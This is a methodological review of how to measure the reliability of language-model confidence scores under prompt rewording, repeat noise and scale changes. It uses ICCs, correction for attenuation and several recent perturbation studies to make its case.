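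Pooling easy and hard datasets can also produce a high ICC. Suppose a model's confidence averages 95 on a set of easy questions and 75 on a hard set of the same size. Within each set, the questions differ by a standard deviation of 1 point and the prompts add noise of 2 points, so the ICC is 0.20 in both. Pooling the sets adds a variance of 10² = 100 between questions, because each set's mean is 10 points from the overall mean. The ICC rises to 101 / 105 = 0.96. The score separates the two datasets, but for a user whose questions are all easy or all hard, differences in the score would still mostly reflect noise. Calculating the ICC separately for each dataset avoids this problem.

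Stable errors also raise the ICC. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collects ten yes-or-no judgments per item from language models and compares only items with the same correct judgment. The stable differences between these items were therefore differences in how often the model got them wrong. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93. With an ICC this high, the ten judgments contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, so repeating the question did little to correct a mistake.

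A study that never varies the prompt can get a perfect coefficient even if the score is poor. In a pilot for Zhu's paper, a judge marked 20 answers twice with the same instructions and gave identical marks both times, so its reliability was 1.000. Zhu points out that a bad judge would have got the same value. The value also doesn't measure how much the marks depend on the instructions' wording, since both rounds used the same wording.

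Zhu then simulated a judge whose marks stay the same when a phrasing is repeated but change when the phrasing changes. Across 200 simulated studies, each with 210 answers and three phrasings, the agreement ICC averaged 0.865. The simulation had no remainder, so each phrasing raised or lowered all the marks by the same amount, and the consistency ICC would still have been 1. The agreement ICC varied widely between studies because each had only three phrasings. The middle 90 percent of values ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

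### How noise limits correlation

A low ICC limits how closely a score can correlate with anything else. Write the score as T + E, where T is the item's stable level and E is noise that is independent of T and of the criterion, the quantity with which the researcher compares the score. The noise adds nothing to the covariance with the criterion, but it makes the score's standard deviation larger than that of T by a factor of 1/√ρ, where ρ is the reliability. Therefore

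observed correlation = √ρ × correlation between T and the criterion

The second correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed √ρ. With a reliability of 0.25, the cap is 0.5, even if the researcher measures the criterion perfectly. Averaging the scores from nine variants raises the reliability to (9 × 0.25) / (1 + 8 × 0.25) = 0.75 and the cap to 0.87.

The cap applies to the underlying correlation, so a correlation from a limited sample can exceed it by chance, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes when using √ICC as a ceiling for models that predict human ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on interpretable representations of word meaning, uses the same ceiling and estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 human raters per item when they judge items out of context and 25 to 29 when they judge them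 in context. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the in-context figures imply that a single rating has a reliability of about 0.25. A model that predicted the true values exactly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.5 with one person's in-context ratings.

For uncertainty scores, the criterion is usually whether the answer is correct, and researchers often report AUROC instead of a correlation. AUROC has no equally simple cap, but an idealised case gives a sense of scale. Suppose that T and E follow normal distributions and that the model is right exactly when T is above its median. Then

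AUROC = ½ + (2/π) arcsin √(ρ/2)

With a reliability of 0.25, the AUROC of a single score is 0.73, and averaging the score over nine prompt variants raises it to 0.92. In this example, prompt variation is the only source of noise in the single score. If T, the part of the score that stays the same across prompts, were the length of the question and had nothing to do with correctness, the AUROC would be 0.5 at any reliability. A researcher who picked the length-based score over the first one because it had a higher ICC would be choosing the worse score.

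The figure of 0.87 assumes that the nine variants have independent errors. The ICC counts mistakes that the model makes under every wording as part of the item variance, which makes them harder to notice. These mistakes are part of T in the formula, so they lower the correlation between T and the criterion, and averaging does not remove them. Errors in the correctness labels lower the observed correlation further.

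### Correcting a correlation for noise

If noise shrinks a correlation by a known factor, a researcher can divide by that factor to undo it. Charles Spearman proposed this correction in 1904. When both quantities are noisy, it is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Suppose stated confidence has a correlation of 0.30 with human ratings of question difficulty. If the reliability is 0.50 for confidence and 0.72 for the ratings, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.50 × 0.72) = 0.50. A researcher would expect this correlation after averaging confidence over unlimited prompt variants and difficulty ratings over unlimited raters.

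Researchers only have estimates of the reliabilities, which can make the correction fail. If the estimate for confidence were 0.10 instead of 0.50, the corrected correlation would be 1.12, which is impossible. If the estimate were negative, it would have no real square root.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compares two scores for how hard an image is to learn: the size of a model's error early in training, and how much the probability of the right label fluctuates during training. The images come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of about 500 training images each. Li and Ni trained the model with two random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training), averaged each score over the seeds, and applied Spearman's correction to the correlation between the two scores within each class. The corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude in 70 of the 100 classes.

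The largest value was about 24,000, but its size has no meaning. A value that large can occur only when the product of the two reliabilities is near one billionth, the minimum Li and Ni set so that the formula always gave a result. Noise in the reliabilities may not explain all 70 cases. The correlations and reliabilities came from the same two seeds, and in this dataset the two scores' errors within a seed have a correlation of 0.28. Shared errors raise the observed correlation even before the correction. Li and Ni present the corrected values as a demonstration of the failure, not as estimates.

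#### Why the mean squared error is infinite

Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error is still infinite when both estimated reliabilities are positive, even if the correlation is calculated from one set of seeds and the reliabilities from others. If r is the observed correlation and a and b are the estimated reliabilities, the square of the corrected correlation is r²/(ab), which is larger than r²/a because b is below 1.

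The proof then assumes that the probability of a falling in any small interval just above zero is at least proportional to the interval's width. The average of 1/a is then at least a constant times the integral of 1/t from 0 to some small δ. This integral is infinite, because starting it at ε instead of 0 gives ln(δ/ε), which grows without limit as ε approaches 0. With separate seeds, r is independent of a and b once the true values of the images are fixed, so a small r does not tend to offset a small a. The average of the squared correction is therefore infinite. Because the true correlation lies between −1 and 1, the mean squared error is infinite too. The proof does not require the noise to be normally distributed.

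The theorem holds for any finite number of items, but it matters mainly when there are few items and the reliability is low. The probability of a reliability estimate near zero falls exponentially as the number of items grows, and with a fixed positive reliability the corrected correlation converges on the true one. Cutting off impossible values at 1 and −1 makes the error finite but leaves many estimates at those limits. In a simulation with 50 items, three measurements per item, a reliability of 0.2 for their average and a true correlation of 0.4, the mean squared error was 0.52 with this cut-off and 0.12 with no correction.

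#### When to decline the correction

Li and Ni propose correcting a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero in an F-test at the 10 percent level. If either fails, the researcher reports the uncorrected correlation and says so. To pass, the estimated reliability of the average has to be above about 0.26 with 50 items and three measurements each, or 0.09 with 500 items.

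If both pass, the researcher divides by the upper confidence bounds of the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes the correction smaller. For example, suppose both estimates are 0.40 in a study with 50 items and three measurements. The upper bounds are then 0.57, so an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.53, whereas Spearman's formula would give 0.75. The researcher sets any result above 1 to 1 and any result below −1 to −1.

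In the simulation with 50 items, the rule made no correction in 87 percent of runs, and its mean squared error was 0.12, the same as without correction. With 500 items, it made no correction in 12 percent of runs and reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.048. Using the rule with few items leaves a large error when the true correlation is high. With 50 items and a true correlation of 0.8, its error was 0.42, about the same as the uncorrected 0.43, while a method that sets a minimum reliability by simulation had an error of 0.29.

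With a looser 25 percent level for the test, the rule declined in three of the 100 image classes and gave a possible value in all 100. These values may still be inaccurate, because in classes of this size the rule could multiply a correlation by almost nine before the cut-off. Better evidence comes from all 50,000 images together, with the two scores taken from different seeds and the reliabilities from two more. There the rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88, while Spearman's formula gave between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on which seeds were used for the scores and which for the reliabilities. These results are fairly close to each other, but the true correlation is unknown.

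Separate runs matter for uncertainty scores too. If a researcher calculates semantic entropy and the share of agreeing answers from the same ten samples, an unrepresentative batch distorts both scores. Their correlation is then too high, and dividing by the reliabilities raises it further. Li and Ni's simulation used a true correlation of 0.7, a single-run reliability of 0.5 and two runs. An error correlation of 0.3 between the scores added 0.15 to the estimated correlation, and an error correlation of 0.6 added 0.29. The excess halved each time the number of runs doubled. Taking the two scores from different runs removed the excess.

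## How a prompt perturbation test is designed

A prompt perturbation test produces the table of items and prompt variants. It tests for perturbation invariance, which Matta and colleagues define strictly. If two wordings of a question mean the same, a given answer should get exactly the same confidence under both. They reason that a belief about the world depends on what a question means, so a score that changes with the wording must reflect something other than that belief. Xia and colleagues call a score robust if its values for a given answer differ by no more than a margin, ε, under any two equivalent prompts.

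### Choosing the score

A researcher tests one score at a time, and the choice of score determines which parts of the prompt can vary. For stated confidence, the researcher can reword the question, the instruction for answering it, or the request for a confidence value.

Calculating a token-probability score doesn't require asking the model how confident it is, and adding that request to the prompt may change the score. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compared prompts with and without the request. It slightly shifted the internal values used to calculate token probabilities in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but had no significant effect in instruction-tuned models. To be safe, a researcher comparing token scores should include the request in every variant or in none.

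### Kinds of change

A paraphrase of a question can add or remove information without anyone noticing. In the titanium case, a writer who corrected "atomic weight" to "atomic number" would remove the question's only error, which is a reason for doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a study of false answers, uses 30 paraphrases of each question that are meant to add no hints.

The same study also varies the instruction. One version is "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." and another is "Give the most likely factual answer." The second arguably makes a different request by inviting a guess, so a model that would otherwise have declined might reasonably answer with low confidence.

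Changing the order of multiple-choice options is harmless only if no option refers to another. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list. The researcher also has to track the content of the chosen option rather than its letter, or the same answer will look like a new one when it moves from B to D.

Layout covers spacing, line breaks, capitals and punctuation. These rarely affect meaning, but a capital letter distinguishes "Polish" from "polish", and indentation can change what a program does.

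Changing the confidence scale can affect the scores themselves as well as their units. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up 78.2 to 92.1 percent of the responses on a scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 improved metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers given the model's accuracy. A coarser scale also forces rounding, so a model that would have stated 87 out of 100 has to choose 17 or 18 out of 20, which convert to 85 and 90. A test can also reverse the scale by asking for the probability that the answer is wrong, but a model that misreads the direction will then seem to have switched between high and low confidence.

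Text that looks irrelevant to a question may still be informative. People usually mention things for a reason, so a model may treat an added remark as a hint. A sentence about the weather should not affect confidence in a chemistry answer, but a sentence about Saturn's moon Titan could help with the titanium question, and "My class found this one hard" is evidence about the question's difficulty.

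### Checking that the variants mean the same

Researchers can check whether two wordings of a question are equivalent by asking if every correct answer to one would also be correct for the other. For two instructions, they can ask if the same response would satisfy both. People who have not seen the scores should make these judgments, because a researcher who has seen them may discard the variants that reveal a problem.

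Software can write the variants, but it needs supervision. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026) used a separate paraphrasing model and raised its temperature in 25 steps, generating ten paraphrases at each. The paraphrases stayed close to the original at low temperatures but could drift in meaning or become garbled at high ones. Barrie and colleagues therefore treat only the low temperatures as a test of equivalent wordings. They left the sentence specifying the output format unchanged, and they recommend publishing any variants that a researcher edits by hand.

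In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) automated part of the check for a study of language models as judges. Their program confirms that both instructions in a pair request the same set of answers, that "yes" means the same thing in both, that the vocabulary fits the task and that the two are not near-duplicates. The check on "yes" addresses a mistake in an earlier version of their benchmark, which included an instruction where "yes" had the opposite meaning and so inflated disagreement for every judge. They acknowledge that the program can't show whether "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard for a model, and nobody independently rated the pairs for equivalence.

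Rewording only the instruction leaves fewer wordings to check. *JudgeSense* has 880 items but only 40 pairs of instructions, so a reader can inspect every pair. Paraphrasing 100 questions ten times each, by contrast, produces 1,000 new wordings to check.

Researchers cannot exhaustively verify that different versions of a prompt mean the same thing, as Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) say in *The Unsampled Truth*. They gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models and crossed five versions each of the persona, the instruction, the question and the option symbols, such as 1–5 or a–e. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the question did. A change in meaning is unlikely to explain the effect of the symbols, because they have no meaning of their own.

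A test can sample variants from ordinary wordings to estimate how much a score would vary in normal use. It can also search for the most damaging wording, as Obadinma and Zhu (2025) do in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, to estimate how much someone could deliberately change the score.

### Holding the answer fixed

To measure how wording alone affects a confidence score, the researcher has to change the prompt while keeping the answer the same. If a model answers "titanium" with a confidence of 0.9 under one wording and "tantalum" with 0.5 under another, the drop may be correct because the two scores apply to different claims.

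To hold the answer fixed when testing stated confidence, the researcher has the model answer once, then shows it the question and its recorded answer under each prompt variant and asks only for its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses a prompt of this kind, which asks the model to place its earlier answer in one of ten probability classes without any reasoning. For a token score, the researcher appends the recorded answer to each prompt and reads the probabilities of its tokens. The answer can't be held fixed for semantic entropy, because semantic entropy measures the variation among sampled answers. Xia and colleagues leave such scores out of their framework.

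Xia and colleagues take a less strict approach. They let the model answer under each prompt, have another language model judge which answers match the one from a default prompt, and calculate the variation in confidence over the matching answers only. This is closer to normal use, but it can hide instability. If a question's answer changes under every prompt except the default, only one confidence value remains, so their formula gives a standard deviation of zero and the question counts as perfectly robust. Reporting both the share of changed answers and the variation in confidence would reveal this instability.

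Keeping the answer fixed also limits what the test can show. A deployed system writes a new answer for each prompt, so its users see both the answer and the score change. To learn how such a system behaves, a researcher should regenerate the answers, and also run the fixed-answer test to find out how much of the change comes from the score itself.

### Running unchanged repeats

A score can vary between runs even when the prompt stays the same, so the test has to separate this variation from the effect of changing the prompt. *JudgeSense* does this by sending each item to the judge four times, twice with instruction A and then twice with a reworded instruction B. The loss of agreement due to rewording is the agreement between repeats of the same instruction minus the agreement between the two instructions.

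The study examines the decisions of 25 judges on four tasks, but the same design can be applied to uncertainty scores. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, 0.057 when they judged whether statements were true, 0.045 when they chose the better of two responses, and 0.034 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Much of the drop for coherence comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed the ratings to high and low, the drop shrank to 0.074.

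Two judges on the coherence task show why the baseline is needed. When an instruction was repeated unchanged, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time, while a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for only 63.0 percent of items. When the instruction was reworded, Llama gave the same rating on 66.8 percent of items and DeepSeek on 62.8 percent, so without the baseline they would look about equally sensitive to wording. Rewording lowered agreement by 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 0.2 points for DeepSeek.

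The DeepSeek figure does not rule out an effect of wording, because noise makes that effect look smaller. Suppose a noiseless judge changes its yes-or-no decision on 10 percent of items when the instruction is reworded. Its repeat agreement is 1.00 and its agreement across wordings is 0.90, a difference of 0.10. If noise then flips each decision with a probability of 0.2, repeat agreement falls to 0.68 and agreement across wordings to 0.644. The measured difference is now only 0.036, although the underlying effect of wording is the same.

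Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result if repeat agreement is below 0.90, which rules out 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. They saw the problem when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and the apparent effect of rewording fell from 0.206 to 0.124.

For a numerical score, the researcher can avoid this shrinkage by subtracting variances, as long as the noise averages out. If an item's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings with one run each, and 3 points across repeats of one wording, the wording accounts for a standard deviation of √(5² − 3²) = 4 points, rather than the 2 points found by subtracting the standard deviations.

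Repeats are necessary even when the temperature is set to zero. Nearly all the judges in *JudgeSense* ran at zero, yet repeat agreement was as low as 0.630. Barrie and colleagues attribute such variation partly to the hardware, where parallel calculations can give slightly different results each time. They run one prompt 30 times before they test any paraphrases. Meyer and colleagues asked for confidence in the same fixed answers under two alternative prompts but did not repeat the original one, so they cannot separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between repeats.

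A perturbation test should count unusable outputs separately. In one of Barrie and colleagues' tasks, sorting survey answers by political issue, agreement across paraphrases rose sharply once they removed responses in the wrong format. The original instability came mostly from formatting, so tightening the definitions of the issues would not have fixed it.

### Deciding what to average over

Li and Ni propose a rule for deciding which variants to pool after the runs. If the description of the reported result does not mention a particular prompt feature, and the feature's versions are interchangeable, the researcher averages over them. If the description does mention the feature, as in "accuracy with two examples", the researcher reports a separate result for each version. The researcher should settle this before the analysis and, when in doubt, keep the versions separate.

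Li and Ni tested every model on ARC-Easy, a set of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions. They used four instruction wordings and four option orders, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two. Averaged over wordings and orders, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points without examples and led by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen a 6.4-point lead, which matches neither result. Across four benchmarks, the ranking reversed in this way for 16 of 270 pairs of models, and pooling the settings gave a single winner for 15 of those 16.

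Analyzing the settings separately reduces statistical power somewhat. In simulations where the ranking was the same in both settings, Li and Ni's separate analysis identified it for 89.5 percent of pairs, compared with almost 100 percent for the pooled analysis. That seems a small loss in exchange for avoiding a false winner.

Naming a feature correctly can be harder than the rule suggests. Adding two examples lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 to 12 points under three of the wordings, but by 51 points under the fourth. When Li and Ni presented the same examples as earlier turns of a conversation instead of writing them into the question, the drop disappeared. A complete description of the setting therefore had to include the layout of the examples as well as their number.

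These results concern accuracy, but the same rule applies to uncertainty scores. A paper that reports "stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100" specifies the scale but not the wording of the request. It should average its results over different wordings and report results for any other scale separately.

### How many variants to use

Li and Ni also measured how reliably a model's right and wrong answers show which questions are hard for it. On ARC-Easy, a single configuration (one wording, one option order and one number of examples) gave a reliability of at most 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for each of the 13 models that scored above chance. For the two models near chance, averaging raised it from 0.04 to only about 0.55, because their answers contained little information about difficulty.

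The Spearman-Brown formula converts these figures into a number of variants. To reach a reliability of 0.90, a model that starts at 0.65 needs five variants, while Llama-3.2-1B, which starts at 0.15, needs about 51. Because the number depends on the model, a researcher should run a small pilot first. Confidence scores may need fewer variants, because a graded score can carry more information than a right-or-wrong mark, but Li and Ni did not test that.

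The 32 configurations contain only four wordings, so they are better evidence about combinations of those wordings than about new ones. When Li and Ni fitted their rankings on two wordings and tested them on the other two, the direction reversed in 34 of 1,324 checks, compared with 1 of 1,305 when they held out option orders instead. In a study like theirs, a fifth wording would probably add more information than a fifth option order.

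The three wordings in the four-item table were far too few to measure the size of the wording effect, and even ten would leave it uncertain. If the shifts between wordings are normally distributed with an estimated standard deviation of 8 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about 5.5 to 14.6 points with ten wordings, and from 6.4 to 10.8 with thirty.

If the budget is limited, cutting items is often better than cutting wordings. Barrie and colleagues' full set of tests cost about $158 with GPT-3.5, and a random 2 percent of the data still reproduced the basic trends for most of their datasets.

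### Choosing the statistic and the margin

Researchers can reach different conclusions depending on which statistics they use to summarise a test. The table shows these statistics for the four-item example, which has scores from 0 to 100.

| Statistic | Value in the example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean within-item standard deviation | 8.2 points | A few very large changes |
| Items whose scores all lie within 20 points of each other | 3 of 4 | How far the others moved |
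| Items whose decision changes at a threshold of 80 | 2 of 4 | Changes far from the threshold |
| Agreement ICC | 0.62 | The size of the changes in points |
| Consistency ICC | 0.98 | Shifts that affect all items alike |

To get the first value, the researcher calculates the standard deviation of each row, 8.2, 9.1, 7.5 and 8.2 points, and averages them. (This divides by the number of variants. Dividing by one less, as is usual when the variants are a sample, gives about 10 points.)

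Xia and colleagues use this statistic and link it to their margin. If an item's scores all lie within ε of one another, their standard deviation can't exceed ε/2. With a margin of 10 points, the mean standard deviation can therefore be at most 5, and the example fails because its mean is higher. But a low mean does not prove that a score is robust. A mean of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 could come from 1,000 questions that each vary a little, or from 20 that swing between 0 and 1 like the titanium question and 980 that never change. Reporting the share of items outside the margin distinguishes these cases.

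Decision changes are the easiest statistic to act on, but they apply to a single threshold. Only the intraclass correlation (ICC) compares score changes across prompts with the differences between items. For labels, Barrie and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, and treat 0.8 as a rough guide rather than a pass mark.

A suitable margin depends on how people will use the score. Suppose a team accepts answers with a confidence of 80 or more and checks the rest, and about 1 percent of its scores fall in each one-point interval near 80. A shift of 2 points in one direction then changes about 2 percent of the decisions. If the team can tolerate that, 2 points is a reasonable margin. The calculation fails if many scores are exactly 80, because a one-point drop would then send all those answers for checking. Since model scores cluster so strongly on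 a few values, the team would do better to put the threshold between those values.

The researcher should fix the margin before seeing any results. Bellibatlu and colleagues disclose that they set theirs, a loss of 0.02 in agreement, after they had the first judge's results. The late choice hardly matters for coherence, where the average loss was nine times the margin. It matters more for relevance, where the loss was 0.034 and did not significantly exceed the margin once they accounted for similarities between judges from the same developer.

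To claim invariance, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the change that lies entirely inside the margin. A non-significant change is not enough. On the relevance task, Qwen 3.6 Flash's agreement changed by an estimated +0.002, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.018, which supports invariance within 0.02 for the wordings tested. On the preference task, the estimated change for the DeepSeek judge was zero, but the interval ran from −0.038 to 0.038, so a loss of almost twice the margin remained possible.

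Even a narrow interval around zero may only mean that the model did not use the part of the prompt that changed. Schwager and colleagues give this explanation for the smallest Llama model in their study. Its answers hardly changed when they reworded some components of the prompt, but the answers also hardly depended on the assigned persona. A test can guard against mistaking this for robustness by including some variants with changed evidence, which should change the score.

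## Experiments that change only the wording of the prompt

Kim and Kang point out that studies that change a prompt usually change the answer too. Meyer and colleagues avoided this by fixing the answers first. They had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answer 100 trivia questions, then dropped one about the origin of French fries because its correct answer is disputed, leaving 99. In a separate call, each model gave the probability that its own answer was true. Meyer and colleagues call this score P(True), but the models wrote the number out, so it is stated confidence, not the token-based score of the same name.

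Each model then rated the same answers under two more prompts. The paraphrase asked for the probability that the answer was correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The reversed prompt asked for the probability that the answer was incorrect, which Meyer and colleagues subtracted from one. The table compares the scores from both prompts with the original scores.

| Model | New prompt | Mean absolute change | Answers that moved by 0.2 or more | Answers that crossed 0.8 |
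|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9 of 99 | 9 of 99 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversed | 0.043 | 4 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversed | 0.066 | 7 of 99 | 6 of 99 |

If a system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the choice of prompt would change its decision on 4 to 9 percent of answers. Some of these changes may be noise, especially for Sonnet, which ran at its default temperature, and the original prompt was not repeated to measure that noise. The counts are too small to rank the prompts, because 9 out of 99 is compatible with an underlying rate of about 5 to 16 percent, and 4 out of 99 with about 2 to 10 percent.

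The effect on discrimination is even less certain. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while the reversed prompt lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.909. But Sonnet had only 8 wrong answers and 91 correct ones, which form 728 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. A drop of 0.05 is about 36 of those pairs, so a single wrong answer could cause the whole drop by moving above 36 correct ones in the ranking.

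Meyer and colleagues also had each model answer every question three more times, and scored the original answer by the share of new answers that matched it. All three matched for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, so these errors received the highest possible confidence score. The agreement score's AUROC was 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence that the models stated with their original answers. Mistakes that recur this consistently would probably also recur if the prompt were reworded.

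### Is the difference larger than repeat noise?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had a particular condition. The four tasks concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 cases, and they ran each prompt five times with each of four models: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Because the question names the condition, the model rates the same claim under every prompt.

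The alternative prompt was the standard one with a notice at the top, telling the model that its estimates would be scored by their squared error. This adds information, so it is not strictly a paraphrase. But it should make no difference to a model that already reports what it believes. If the model believes the probability is p and reports q, its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the loss is smallest when q equals p. If the notice were about absolute error instead, the expected loss would be p + q(1 − 2p), and the best report would be 1 for any p above one half and 0 for any p below it. Yamin and colleagues also wrote a prompt of this kind, and a change in the scores under it would not be a sign of instability.

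Under the standard prompt, repeated reports for the same patient had a standard deviation of 0.0965, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and task. The root-mean-square difference between the two prompts averaged 0.1228. Variation between runs could account for this difference. If each run has a standard deviation of σ and the runs are independent, the difference between two runs has a variance of 2σ², and so a standard deviation of 1.41σ, or about 0.136 here. The observed difference is smaller than that, so it does not show that the notice added to the noise.

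This calculation applies only if the study compared single runs. The difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of only √(2/5) σ, or 0.63σ. The table gives both thresholds.

| Model | Standard deviation of repeats | Difference between prompts | Expected from noise, single runs | Expected from noise, averages of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.1100 | 0.1084 | 0.1556 | 0.0696 |
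| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.0889 | 0.0700 | 0.1257 | 0.0562 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0905 | 0.0945 | 0.1280 | 0.0572 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0965 | 0.2182 | 0.1365 | 0.0610 |

The formula in the paper subtracts one report from another within each repetition, so the column for single runs should be the right one. If so, only Llama's difference exceeds the noise. Subtracting the noise variance leaves √(0.2182² − 2 × 0.0965²) = 0.17, or 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

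However, the published numbers do not fit the formula well. With independent single runs, the difference between prompts should be at least as large as the standard deviation of the repeats, even if the second prompt produced no noise. In 7 of the 16 combinations it is smaller. For example, GPT-5 with high reasoning on the fever task has a standard deviation of 0.1003 and a difference of 0.0675. The runs within a repetition may have been correlated, or the calculation may have averaged the five runs before comparing the prompts. Averaging would fit the data, since all 16 differences are above 0.63 standard deviations. It would also reverse the conclusion for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, because their differences would then exceed the noise. It is hard to say which conclusion is right for those two models without the individual reports, but Llama's difference is too large to be noise either way.

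The size of the notice's effect on Llama depends on the task. For heart disease, the difference between prompts is 0.2403, slightly above the 0.225 expected from single noisy runs. For diabetes, it is 0.2520, although repeated reports had a standard deviation of 0.0404. The published standard deviations cover only the standard prompt, so the notice might have made Llama's reports noisier instead of shifting them. But the noise would have to be about six times as large under the new prompt to explain the diabetes result without any shift, which seems unlikely.

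Repeat noise has a standard deviation of 0.0965, so a patient whose average estimate is 0.30 will often get 0.20 or 0.40 from a single run. A doctor who acts on one run has at least as much reason to worry about this noise as about the wording.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* tests another instruction about how to report confidence, which tells the model to make its stated confidence reflect its internal probabilities. Neither the average stated confidence nor the correlation between stated confidence and those probabilities changed significantly. Both measures summarize many questions, so individual scores may still have changed.

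### Stable averages and unstable items

The same limitation applies to the largest wording test among these studies, by Zong, Li and colleagues (2026). *I-CALM* studies prompts that encourage a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Before relying on the model's stated confidence for this purpose, Zong and colleagues checked whether that confidence depends on wording. They gave GPT-4o mini 14,267 factual questions under four equivalent templates at a temperature of zero. Under each template, the model answered about 62 percent incorrectly, the Brier score was about 0.34 or 0.35, and the correlation between stated confidence and token probability was between 0.52 and 0.55. They conclude that superficial wording does not strongly affect stated confidence.

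With so many questions, the 95 percent interval for each Brier score extends only about 0.006 either way, so the templates clearly made little difference to average performance. But none of the statistics compares a question's score under one template with its score under another. The invented example below shows what they can miss.

| Question | Answer | Confidence, template 1 | Confidence, template 2 |
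|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | Correct | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Under both templates the mean confidence is 0.65, the Brier score is 0.265 and the AUROC is 0.75. Yet every confidence score changes by 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.8 all four decisions change. The consistency form of the ICC is −0.88. The Brier score and the AUROC stay the same because they, like the calibration error, depend only on which confidence values go with correct answers and which go with wrong ones. Swapping values among the correct answers, or among the wrong answers, changes none of these three metrics.

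The stable correlation with token probability does not rule this out either. If the token probabilities were identical under two templates, and stated confidence correlated with them at 0.54 each time, the two sets of stated values could still correlate with each other at anywhere from −0.42 to 1. A negative correlation is implausible for a model running at zero temperature, but the published averages do not show how high the correlation is.

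*Look It Up* gives item-level evidence on a much smaller scale. Scores under two instructions had correlations of at least 0.84, with web search on or off, but a query's two scores could still differ considerably. If the scores have the same standard deviation under both instructions, a correlation of 0.84 implies that the difference between a query's two scores has a standard deviation √(2 × 0.16) = 0.57 times as large.

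Rewording the prompt can also shift a model's average confidence. Zong and colleagues tested five prompt variants on 7,870 multiple-choice questions in nine subjects. They ran each question ten times and took the median confidence, which removes much of the variation between runs. On the 381 history questions, the expected calibration error was 0.279 under one variant and between 0.346 and 0.352 under the other four. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 0.87 under the first variant and 0.91 to 0.92 under the others. Zong and colleagues still describe the score as robust because the 95 percent intervals for the variants overlap. Overlap is a weak test here because every variant used the same questions. Comparing each question with itself across variants would remove the differences between questions and could detect a much smaller shift.

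A researcher comparing the calibration of two models can rely on the stable averages that Zong and colleagues found for GPT-4o mini, at least for the four templates. These averages are less useful to someone deciding whether to check a particular answer, because they could stay the same even if a rewording moved that answer's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5.

### Changing the scale

If changing the confidence scale only changed the units, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, a model that outputs 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 would output 98 on a scale from 60 to 100, because 98 is 95 percent of the way from 60 to 100. A model that outputs 95 again gets a converted score of (95 − 60)/40 = 0.875, so its confidence appears to have dropped from 0.95 even though it gave the same number.

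Dai and Wang found that models adapt poorly to changes in the confidence scale. On a scale from 60 to 100, all six of their main models gave values clustered near the top. The middle 90 percent of Qwen3-30B's responses covered only 3.1 percent of the range, or just over one point. Metacognitive efficiency fell for every model, and for GPT-5.2 it fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21 percent of a model's responses were clearly outside the range. Even lowering the upper limit from 100 to 97 reduced efficiency by 0.02 for each model, which suggests that 100 serves as a default answer.

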